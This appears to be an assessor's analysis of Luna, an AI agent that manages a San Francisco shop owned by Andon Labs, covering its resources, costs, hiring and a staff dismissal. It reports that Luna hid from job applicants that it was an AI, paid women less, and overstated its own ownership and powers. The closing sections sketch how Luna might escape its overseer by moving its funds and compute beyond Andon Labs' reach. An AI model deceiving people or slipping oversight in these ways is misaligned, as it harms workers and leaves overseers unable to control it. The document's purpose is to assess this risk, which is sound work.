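An AI can't be a party to a lease, so the premises needed a human signature. Andon Labs signed for three years at $7,500 a month, a total commitment of $270,000. Luna's whole budget would cover only 13 months of that, so the landlord is relying on Andon Labs for the rest. The company could reduce the bill by subletting or negotiating an early exit, but Luna could do neither in its own name. News Anyway describes the shop as a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs owns. An assessor should read the lease to see which company owes the rent, because a parent company usually isn't liable for a subsidiary's debts unless it has guaranteed them.

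### Luna's account of its own powers

On Andon Market's website, Luna writes, "I own this store." But in an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said that it received no pay and that Andon Labs fully owned the shop. The second statement is correct. A model can claim ownership when it writes an advertisement and deny it when asked who the owner is, so an assessor should check company records to see who owns the shop.

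Thirteen days after the opening, Luna answered sceptics on the forum Hacker News in *On Running a Real Business*. One had asked for logs that separated Luna's decisions from those of humans. Luna instead gave examples, such as orders for tinned seafood that nobody had approved beforehand. It also wrote that it could "technically" fire employees. When a dismissal happened four months later, Luna only recommended it, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

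According to the same post, Luna couldn't create accounts on sites like Hacker News, even with permission, and had to ask "the Board" for help when a checkout tool broke. An assessor should test these limits too, since an agent can be wrong about what it can't do.

Other people have also exaggerated Luna's role. The description of *World's first AI store manager*, a September 2026 episode of Kim Komando's show, credits Luna with signing the lease and putting people on the payroll, but Andon Labs did both.

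### The completed inventory

The removal times below are estimates, because nobody has reported measuring them. Some entries under "title" are inferences from Andon Labs' ownership of the business.

| Resource | Control | Title | Who can remove it, and how fast | What would remain with Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and computing power | Andon Labs, as Anthropic's customer | Anthropic owns the model | Either company, in minutes | Nothing that can run |
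| Tools: phone, email, cameras, internet | Luna, with Andon Labs able to intervene | Andon Labs or the providers | Andon Labs or a provider, in minutes | The skill of using them, and orders already placed |
| Money | Luna, through the card and bank account, and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs or the bank, in minutes | The use of goods already bought |
| Premises | Whoever has the keys | The landlord, with a lease to Andon Labs | Andon Labs in a day; the landlord in weeks or months, if the rent stops | Nothing |
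| Workers | The workers | Nobody, though Andon Labs has contracts | A worker at any moment; Andon Labs in days | Perhaps a former worker's willingness to help |
| Suppliers' goodwill | The suppliers | Nobody | Each supplier, at the next order | A little, among those who like dealing with Luna |
| Publicity | Reporters and the public, while Luna writes the website | Andon Labs owns the accounts and brand | Andon Labs can close accounts in minutes, but fame fades over months | A known name, unless Andon Labs gives it to another agent |
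| Memory | Luna and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs in minutes, or Luna by losing track of it | General skills in the weights |

Luna has the use of a bank account, a shop and a staff, but Andon Labs has delegated nearly all of these and can take most of them back on the same afternoon. It therefore helps to group an inventory by who can remove each item as well as by what the item does. For example, Luna could lose either its phone or its email with little effect, but both depend on the same company.

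The suppliers' goodwill is the resource that depends least on Andon Labs. Luna wrote that it had arranged consignment deals with local artists, a form of credit in which the artists leave their work in the shop and are paid only when it sells. But the artists probably trust the shop because it has a street address and a company behind it, and they might refuse the same terms to Luna alone.

Luna and the workers also depend on each other. When two doctors tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the clerk to take a payment. The Next Web reports that the purchase took about two weeks of emails. If an overseer switched Luna off without changing how the checkout works, the shop would close too.

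### How Luna hired its staff

Luna posted jobs on Indeed and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and some applicants got an offer after just one. Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they lacked retail experience.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one remarked that the camera was off, it replied that it had no face. It explained that mentioning AI in a job listing would confuse candidates and deter good ones. Luna therefore gained some of its applicants' time by withholding a fact it thought would put them off. An assessor can't assume that Luna would recruit as easily if it had to disclose this at the start.

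According to Success, Luna set female employees' pay $2 an hour lower than that of a man it hired. It also updated the staff handbook after seeing a worker check a phone on camera during a quiet hour. The day after the opening, it lost the rota and had to email all the employees to ask someone to come in.

The workers' contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company decide what the worker is paid. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. TechFeed describes one case in which Luna approved a seven-day working week, which can require extra pay in California. The guarantee protects workers from Luna's mistakes and makes the jobs more attractive than any Luna could offer alone.

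### The dismissal of August 2026

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's own handbook called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. But Luna had lost track of the handbook. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, and that the worker opened the shop 68 minutes late on one shift.

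Barmann (2026) recounts other problems in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. The worker bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission. Later, Luna told the worker to "STOP" leaving for the store because nobody else was watching the shop.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found the rules and recommended only a warning. A manager then told it that the worker had already had several formal conversations, and asked whether this was really the right place for the worker. Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, admitted this was a leading question. Luna then recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) reports that Luna also thought a conversation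 would be the best way to tell the worker, which meant a human had to do it.

Reports disagree about how much Luna had done earlier. The Next Web credits it with months of escalating warnings and extra training. TechFeed cites an earlier Andon Labs post in which Luna and a second agent let 27 unexcused late arrivals pass without a warning. Perhaps people at the company gave most of the warnings, since Profile says the formal conversations happened offline. The original messages would settle how much Luna did.

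Andon Labs then replayed the decision with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and stronger models did so more consistently. If the replays included the company's prompts, they test what a model decides once someone has raised the problem, not whether it would have noticed the problem by itself.

Luna was also too quick to choose a replacement. The candidate had missed the first scheduled interview, yet the models recommended hiring them in all 21 replays. Luna couldn't reach any of the candidate's references, but it arranged a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them. Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference and the candidate didn't get the job, so the company's veto over hiring works in practice.

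Luna's authority over the people it hired is weak. One employee called Luna "a damn near non-entity" and said the job was the easiest he had ever had. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the interview, in which the clerk also calls Luna a decent manager. His refusals were probably good for the shop, but an inventory of Luna's resources should not count his hours as fully under its control.

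### What the shop has earned and lost

Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By August, Luna's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186. In mid-September, etailment put sales over five months at about $20,000 and the amount Andon Labs has to pay Anthropic for the AI at about the same. An SFGate reporter who visited that month wrote that sales were far below the AI's cost, so the gap may be larger than those round figures suggest.

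The fall in the balance, about $39,000, probably understates the loss. Adding the $20,000 of sales gives about $59,000 that Luna's account could have paid out, if Andon Labs put in nothing more. A rough estimate of the shop's costs comes to much more than that:

| Cost over five months | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $37,500 | Five months at $7,500 |
| Wages | $24,000 | Assumes one worker for the 56 opening hours a week, at $20 an hour |
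| Stock | $15,000 | Early purchases only |
| AI model | $20,000 | Reported |
| Total | $96,500 | |

Particle News' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* gives the stock figure and early sales of $2,000. The difference between the two matches the early loss of $13,000 that bzh.life reports. On these figures the shop lost about $76,500 in five months, roughly twice the fall in the balance, although it still has some of the stock. The wages are a guess, but rent, stock and the model come to $72,500 without them. Andon Labs must therefore be paying for part of the business from outside Luna's account.

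Luna calculated that the shop needed sales of about $500 a day to break even, but sales have averaged about $130. Luna's estimate looks too low, because rent, wages and the model cost about $540 a day before the shop buys any stock. If stock costs half its selling price, the shop needs sales of about $1,080 a day, about eight times its average so far.

Some of Luna's choices made this worse. It charged $48 for a history book that normally costs $25. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. But these mistakes are also evidence that Luna can act, since it placed orders, the goods arrived, and somebody paid. The losses don't show that Luna is harmless, because it can spend money and direct people without making a profit.

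Andon Labs may not need the shop to be profitable. SFist reports that the founders never expected it to be lucrative, and Barmann sees no clear purpose for it beyond marketing the company. The company describes its business on Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In September it opened a waitlist for Pion, the software behind its own businesses, so that other people could hand a business to an agent. It therefore benefits if Luna looks independent. It also published the reminders and leading questions that make Luna look dependent, which is a reason to take its accounts seriously, though stories about an AI boss forgetting its own rules also attract publicity.

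The published figures for the shop run only to mid-September. Screens in the shop display sales to the dollar, so an assessor could get a newer total by visiting.

### Luna as it stands

Luna can direct tens of thousands of dollars, commission work from strangers by phone and recruit people. This conclusion is firm because outsiders have seen the goods, contractors and employees. It is equally firm that Luna can't hold the lease or employ anyone in its own name, and that Andon Labs can stop Luna.

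How much Luna does without prompting is less certain. The Next Web argues that every important decision has followed a human prompt, whereas Luna writes that most of its decisions happen without human input. Both could be true if Luna orders seafood on its own but needs prompting to deal with a difficult employee. Andon Labs could find out by logging its prompts for a month, then sending none the next month except in an emergency.

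Luna's future gains are mostly a guess. It has applied for a loan, according to bzh.life, but the report doesn't give the result. A lender would in any case judge the company that had to repay the loan. Luna's fame might attract donations, as Truth Terminal's did, but its audience is used to seeing it as the manager of someone else's shop.

The speed of oversight also needs testing. News Anyway describes a system that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff, who can intervene through Slack. One harmless test would be to have Luna place a large, cancellable order at three in the morning and time the response. The months of lateness don't show that the alerts are slow, because the system may check only whether Luna breaks rules, not whether it enforces them.

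### Luna without Andon Labs

If Andon Labs stopped paying for the model and closed the accounts, Luna would stop at once. This is the firmest conclusion in the assessment, because it depends on who pays the bills and not on how clever Luna is. Goods already ordered would still arrive, and the landlord would still expect rent from whichever company signed the lease.

Suppose instead that the company left Luna its accounts and remained the tenant and employer on paper, but paid for nothing more. Rent, wages and the model cost about $16,400 a month, against sales of about $4,000. The $61,186 would last about five months, even if Luna bought no more stock. That number is a guess, since Luna could cut the opening hours or use a cheaper model. But it would have to change the business substantially to keep going, because sales so far cover only about a quarter of those costs.

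Luna could make the money last much longer by abandoning the shop. If it paid only for its model, at $4,000 a month, $61,186 would last about 15 months. To do this, Luna would need to pay for computing power through an account that Andon Labs couldn't close, before anyone froze the money. There is no report that it has tried, and its trouble with creating accounts suggests it might have failed in April. Later models may do better. An assessor could test this by giving a copy of Luna a small sum of money, with the cooperation of a hosting company.

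Another sponsor could also take over. Luna's notes and supplier contacts would be easy to copy, but the new sponsor would need its own lease and have to persuade the workers to move. The name might be the most valuable part. Andon Labs could sell the name, or keep it and install a different agent as Luna the next day.

### A stronger model in the same shop

Earlier shops offer some evidence that a better model would trade better. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines, run by six models, with total sales of just over $14,000. In Project Vend, a joint experiment with Anthropic, an agent called Claudius ran a shop that began in Anthropic's lunchroom. Newer models helped it find goods, set profitable prices and complete sales, and most of its loss-making weeks disappeared. But Anthropic also gave Claudius new instructions and tools, so the improvement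 can't all be due to the models. Claudius was still easy to exploit because it was so eager to please.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona, is a closer comparison because it also has to attract people from the street. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026) reports that Mona stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food in the summer to avoid waste. In November, after Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, the display case was still empty and customers were walking out. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café has fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

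Luna's own history is similar. In July, while Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, a worker warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded "no issue". A stronger model may reason well about a problem and still fail to look for it, so a scheduled weekly review of the attendance records might help more than a new model.

It is uncertain whether a stronger model could make the shop profitable. The shop would need about eight times its present sales. Even if the model cost nothing, it would need about $810 a day, six times its present sales, because most of its costs are rent and wages. A clever enough agent might sell online or rent out the room for events, and its original instructions don't seem to rule that out. It might also treat people worse. Petersson says that more ruthless models have made more money in the company's tests.

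An assessor can be more confident that the same resources would be more dangerous with a stronger model, if its aims were bad. The card has the same limit whichever model uses it, but a model that can find security flaws, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it took over a simulated company network, can gain more access through email and a browser. A more persuasive model would also be able to do more with the phone line and the staff.
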